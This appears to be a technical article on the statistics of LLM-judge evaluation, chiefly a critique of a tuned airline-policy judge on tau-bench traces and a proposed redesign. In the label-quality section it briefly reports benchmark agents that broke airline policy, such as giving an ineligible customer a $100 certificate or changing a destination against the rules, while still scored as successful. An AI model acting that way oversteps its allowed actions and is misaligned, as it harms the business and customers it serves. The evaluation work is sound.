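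A judge can also match every human label in a small sample by luck. If it matches humans on all 30 labelled traces, PPI treats it as flawless, although its true accuracy could be as low as 89%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented traces for each version, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. This widens the interval without shifting the estimate. The team should disclose that it added these traces.

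How much the judge's verdicts help depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. With $n$ human labels among $N$ judged traces, the human labels are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

For the refund judge, $\rho^2$ is 0.56. If the shop labels 60 of 5,000 traces in a month, the corrected estimate is as precise as one based on about 134 human labels alone. With only 600 judged traces, it would match about 121 labels, so extra machine verdicts soon add little precision.

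*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports the same levelling off in measurements of search quality. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would give on their own. Using only 3,000 machine-judged queries, or 100 for each human label, gave almost the same precision. In a live shop, combining 100 human labels with 8,400 machine judgments produced a ranking of three versions of a search system, and a test with real customers confirmed the order. The uncorrected machine scores couldn't distinguish the three versions.

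Arawjo's rule is to aim for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, where the human labels count for about one and a half times their number. Below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing and the team should use the human labels alone. For pass-or-fail verdicts, these limits correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.4. Accuracy is a poor substitute for $\rho^2$, as the shop's judges show when 80% of traces pass:

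| Judge | Accuracy | $\rho^2$ | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judge | 92% | 0.56 | 227 |
| First judge | 86% | 0.34 | 151 |
| Lenient judge | 86% | 0.25 | 133 |
| Judge that passes everything | 80% | None | 100 |

The correction is still needed when $\rho^2$ or kappa is high. In Arawjo's simulations with strongly biased judges, uncorrected tests had a false-positive rate of about 37%, instead of the intended 5%, even at a kappa of 0.81. Counting each vote of a panel as a separate observation also creates false confidence. In up to 28% of Hossain's comparisons, the difference was significant only when votes were counted this way.

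### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many machine verdicts are available. In their experiments, the reduction was usually smaller, and it exceeded half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

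For pass-or-fail verdicts, simple arithmetic shows where the limit comes from. Suppose an agent passes on 80 of 100 traces and the judge is also right on 80. In the best case, the judge catches all 20 violations and wrongly fails 20 good traces. Its $\rho^2$ is then 0.375, so each human label is worth 1.6. In general, if a share $f$ of traces fail, the best such judge has:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{1-2f}{2(1-f)}$$

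This stays below one half, so $1/(1-\rho^2)$ stays below two.

The refund judge is right on 92% of traces and the agent passes 80%, so the limit doesn't apply and the saving can exceed half. If the agent improves until it passes 95% and the judge keeps the same TPR and TNR, the judge is right on 93% of traces, while a rule that passes everything is right on 95%. The judge's $\rho^2$ drops to 0.31, and 100 human labels are worth about 145 instead of 227.

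The proof doesn't cover Shen and colleagues' method because the method allows some bias, but the error reductions they report are still well below what doubling the human labels would bring. So the shop can't steadily reduce human labelling as the agent improves. The same judge saves fewer labels on a better agent, and each random batch contains fewer of the violations needed to check the judge.

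## The airline-agent judge with 592 traces, worked through

The shop is invented, but the same checks apply to a real case, the airline judge that Mabrouk presented at AI Engineer Europe in April 2026. He runs Agenta, a company that sells tools for evaluating and monitoring agents, so he has a commercial interest in showing that tuning works. But he also called the data imperfect and said the final judge fell well short of the 95% accuracy he would have liked.

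### How he tuned the judge

Mabrouk started with 599 airline traces from τ-bench, a family of simulated customer-service benchmarks. Several models had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. His judge checks only whether the agent obeyed the airline's policy. He recommends separate judges for response style, telling customers what they need to know, and correct tool calls.

No human labelled these traces. The benchmark comes with assertions, statements of what a correct run should contain, and AI turned the results of the policy-related assertions into a verdict and a written reason for each trace. He put 480 traces in a training set and 112 in a validation set, keeping all runs of a task in the same set. GEPA tuned the prompt on the 480 training traces. He used the validation set for the final score, so it served as a test set, and there was no separate development set.

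Getting GEPA to work took several failed attempts:

| Choice | What he tried | What he kept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | Check for violations; assume compliance; assume compliance, with the full policy pasted in | Assume compliance, without the policy |
| Reflection template | GEPA's default; his own | His own |
| Models | GPT-4o as both judge and rewriter, and various smaller or cheaper models | Grok as judge, Gemini as rewriter |

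The prompt that simply asked for violations made the judge invent rules, and its verdicts were close to random. The version he kept tells the judge to assume compliance unless it has a specific reason not to. His reflection template, the prompt for the model that rewrites the judge's prompt, explains that the judge reads airline conversations. It tells the rewriting model to extract real policy rules from the reference reasons and to add, reorder or reword rules as needed.

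He improved the template by stopping GEPA after one round, finding a training trace that the new prompt still got wrong, and editing the template until the next prompt got it right. This is a cheap way to check whether the optimiser can learn anything before paying for a long run. He estimates that the experiments cost $200–300 in total, mostly because the traces are long, with around 200 to 300 iterations in each.

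### Three versions of the result

In the talk, accuracy on the 112 validation traces rises from 61% to 74%. The figures are 69% to 74% in an earlier transcript and 65.2% to 69.6% in the accompanying repository.

| Source | Correct before tuning | Correct after tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, corrected transcript | 68 | 83 | 15 |
| Talk, earlier transcript | 77 | 83 | 6 |
| Repository | 73 | 78 | 5 |

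The 69% is probably a transcription error. Mabrouk gives the starting accuracy as 61% a few minutes earlier in the same transcript, and later describes the gain as about 14 points. The repository's figures are harder to dismiss, and may come from a different run, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the judge and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the rewriter. If so, the gain varies a lot between runs, and the talk may show one of the better ones.

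The two sets add up to 592 traces, and nobody has explained what happened to the other seven. They could hardly change the result, but a published list of exclusions would account for them.

A further figure falls from 98% to 64%, and Mabrouk describes it both as how often the judge says "compliant" and as its recall on compliant traces. For the starting judge, the two are almost the same. For the tuned judge, they describe very different behaviour, as simple arithmetic shows if 70 of the 112 traces are compliant:

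| Meaning of the 64% | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all traces that the judge passes | About 81% | About 63% |
| Share of compliant traces that the judge passes | About 64% | About 90% |

TNR started near zero, so it rose a lot under either reading. But under the first reading the judge misses more than a third of violations, while under the second it catches nine in ten and wrongly fails more than a third of good runs. A confusion matrix would have shown which reading is correct.

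### The starting judge was no better than passing everything

The figure of 70 compliant traces is inferred from the starting judge's results. If the judge passed 98% of traces, it failed two. It was right on 68, so the set contains between 66 and 70 compliant traces, depending on whether those two fail verdicts were right. Mabrouk puts the precision of the judge's fail verdicts near zero, so both were probably wrong and the count is probably 70.

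A judge that passed all 112 traces would then be right on 62.5% of them, two more traces than the starting judge. The starting prompt is therefore a weak baseline, though he deliberately designed it to pass nearly everything until GEPA had found some rules. The tuned judge is right on 13 more traces than a judge that passes everything in the talk's results, and on about 8 more in the repository's, if both used the same validation set.

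### How many tasks are behind the 112 traces

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 airline tasks, each run four times with each of four models, for 16 runs per task. The workshop's code reads files in the τ²-bench format. At 16 traces per task, its 480 training traces would come from exactly 30 tasks and its 112 validation traces from exactly 7. If every task has the same number of traces, no other number per task fits, because the next smaller number that divides both 480 and 112 is eight, which would require 74 tasks, more than the 50 available.

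This is an inference, and the tasks may not all have the same number of traces. If all 50 are in the collection, the validation set has about ten. Either way, the number of independent traces is much smaller than 112:

| Correlation within a task | Worth, 7 tasks | Worth, 10 tasks | 95% interval for 74%, 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 112 | 65–81% |
| 0.1 | 45 | 55 | 60–85% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 28 | 52–88% |
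| 0.5 | 13 | 18 | 47–90% |

The intervals should be wider still because there are only seven groups. At a correlation of 0.3, adjusting for the small number of groups widens the interval from 52–88% to about 47–90%. Every interval except the first includes the majority verdict's 62.5%, although a paired comparison is the better test.

Seven tasks also cover few rules, because each task is so specific. According to the task descriptions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, task 15 tests whether the agent applies the rule that customers can't change a reservation's origin or destination, and task 17 tests whether it can handle three changes at once.

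Training accuracy rose by nine points and validation accuracy by 13. Overfitting to the training traces would normally produce a larger gain on training, so this is mildly reassuring, although the seven tasks may have happened to suit the new rules.

### Testing the two gains

The published results don't include the numbers of gained and lost traces. They can be estimated for the talk's run because the starting judge passed almost everything, so nearly every violation the tuned judge catches is a gain and nearly every good trace it fails is a loss. The repository's starting judge could have behaved differently, so the table shows three possibilities for that run.

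| Reported gain | Assumption | Gained | Lost | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 traces | 64% is the share of traces passed | 27 | 12 | 0.02 |
| 15 traces | 64% is the recall on compliant traces | 38 | 23 | 0.07 |
| 5 traces | No trace got worse | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 5 traces | A few got worse | 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 5 traces | Many got worse | 20 | 15 | 0.50 |

A gain of five traces can't bring p below 0.05 on this test, even if the tuned judge gets no new traces wrong. The gain of 15 looks better, but this test treats the traces as independent. A test that instead flips the sign of each task's net change has only 128 combinations with seven tasks, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.016, which the tuned judge reaches only if it does better on every task. If it gained 6, 5, 4 and 3 traces on four tasks, lost 2 and 1 on two others and broke even on the last, the total gain would still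 be 15, but p would be 0.16.

The tuned judge has learned some rules, so it is probably better than the starting judge, which had none. We know little about how much better it is.

### Whether the validation set stayed a test set

Within a single run, GEPA seems to have used only the 480 training traces. Mabrouk reports that one starting prompt did better than another, that his template beat the default and that Grok with Gemini gave the best results, but he doesn't say which traces he used for these comparisons. He also describes running multiple experiments "to find the one". If he chose between runs by validation accuracy, the 112 traces were a development set and the 74% is too high.

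Suppose he compared ten equally good configurations on those traces, and any two differed on 20% of verdicts. The highest-scoring one would score about 4.6 points too high by luck, or about 7 points with a design effect of 2.5. That would be up to half of the reported gain. If he chose by training accuracy instead, this bias disappears. A log of every validation run would show which method he used.

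He also discusses the starting judge's mistakes right after scoring it on the validation set. If he read validation traces then and later improved the template, he could have carried some of their content into the final prompt. This may not have happened, since he mentions only training examples when describing how he edited the template.

### What agreement with these labels is worth

The 74% measures agreement with generated labels. If those labels match careful human labels on 90% of traces, the judge agrees with humans on between 64% and 84% of traces, or 69% if the mistakes are independent. If they match on 80%, the range is 54% to 94%.

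Nobody has published the match for this collection, but studies of the same benchmark family give reasons to doubt it. Most of them examine the benchmark's own success score, so they are only indirect evidence about labels made from policy assertions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that τ²-bench counts as a complete success although the agent broke required procedures. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a judge flagged 63 airline runs that had received full reward, and a review confirmed 60 of the flags. One agent had offered a $100 certificate to an ineligible customer, and another had changed a flight's destination against the rules.

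*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Only 1 of 152 successful airline runs broke a policy rule in one experiment, and 10 of 189 did in another. It also cites a study in which 17 of 98 passing runs did, so the rate depends on the agent. The rate also depends on how a violation is defined. Many of the confirmed cases in *Beyond Task Completion* were false statements, such as a wrong total or baggage allowance, which a check on completed actions would not catch.

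Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes a run marked as faulty because the agent called a tool that didn't exist, even though it had followed every airline rule. Annotators for Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 47 of 100 airline conversations, and 13 of those errors prevented the agent from completing the task.

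The tasks and labelling programs have also had faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems with the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original tasks. Barres and colleagues describe their airline tasks as verified, so some of these problems may have been fixed. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports that reimplementing its policy rules revealed a fault in its first program, which had paired some completed actions with unrelated results because most τ-bench traces reuse the identifiers that link the two.

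Incomplete labels might also explain why the starting prompt with the full policy did worse. A judge with the whole policy may have found real violations that no assertion covered, and lost points for each one. Mabrouk suspects instead that the long policy left GEPA little room to improve. Human labels on a few dozen of the judge's supposed false alarms would distinguish the two explanations.

### A redesign with the same traces

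The most useful change is to test on more tasks with fewer runs of each. A team starting again from the same collection, assuming 37 tasks with 16 runs each, could divide it like this:

| Set | Tasks | Traces | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 | 144 (all runs) | Generated, with a person checking each new rule against the policy |
| Development | 8 | 32 (4 per task) | One person |
| Test | 20 | 80 (4 per task) | Two people, with a third for disagreements |

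People would label 112 traces, the same number as in the original validation set. At the earlier estimates of $9 to $38 per trace, that would cost about $1,000 to $4,300, excluding the second labeller's pay. The four runs of each task should come from four different models. If the correlation within a task is 0.5, the 80 test traces give as much information as 32 independent traces, compared with 13 for the original 112. Labelling all 320 runs of the 20 test tasks would raise the equivalent number from 32 to only 38.

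Before assigning tasks to sets, the team should repair or drop any with contradictory instructions. It should then balance the sets by type of request, so that each includes both tasks that require a database change and tasks that don't. *Veritas* (2026) finds that the reference solution makes no change to the database on 24 airline tasks. Agents on those tasks mostly fail by doing something they should have refused, while on the others they can also make a permitted change incorrectly.

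The judge can't learn every rule in the airline's policy from nine training tasks, so the policy should go in a fixed part of the prompt, as it does for the shop. Since Mabrouk had better results without the policy, the team can also tune a version without it and compare the two versions on the 32 development traces. With so few traces, they can tell which version is better only if the difference is large.

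Before GEPA starts, someone outside the tuning work should use the human labels to audit the generated ones, and pass on only the counts for each verdict. If the generated fail labels are unreliable, people should label some of the training traces too.

How well the judge must perform depends on its job. Suppose the airline wants it to pick out traces for staff to read, and the test set has 50 passes and 30 fails. A reasonable standard, set before testing, is that the judge must correctly label at least 27 of the fails and 40 of the passes. Staff would then read at most 40 of the 80 traces and find at least 90% of the fails. The tuned judge from the talk would probably fall short on either reading of its 64%, because one implies a TNR of about 63% and the other a TPR of about 64%.

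Even 27 out of 30 leaves a wide interval, from about 68% to 97% if the fails come from 12 tasks and the correlation is 0.5. That may be good enough for deciding which traces staff read first, as long as they also check a random sample of the traces the judge passes, but the judge's verdicts shouldn't stand without review. The simulated customers may also be easier or harder to judge than the airline's real ones.

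This division would not fairly test the prompt Mabrouk has already tuned, because GEPA used the traces from about 30 of the 37 tasks to tune it. But if the count of 37 is right, τ²-bench has 13 airline tasks that are not in his collection. Four human-labelled runs of each would give 52 new test traces. At the same correlation, these would provide as much information as about 21 independent traces, which is more than the 112 traces behind the 74% provide.
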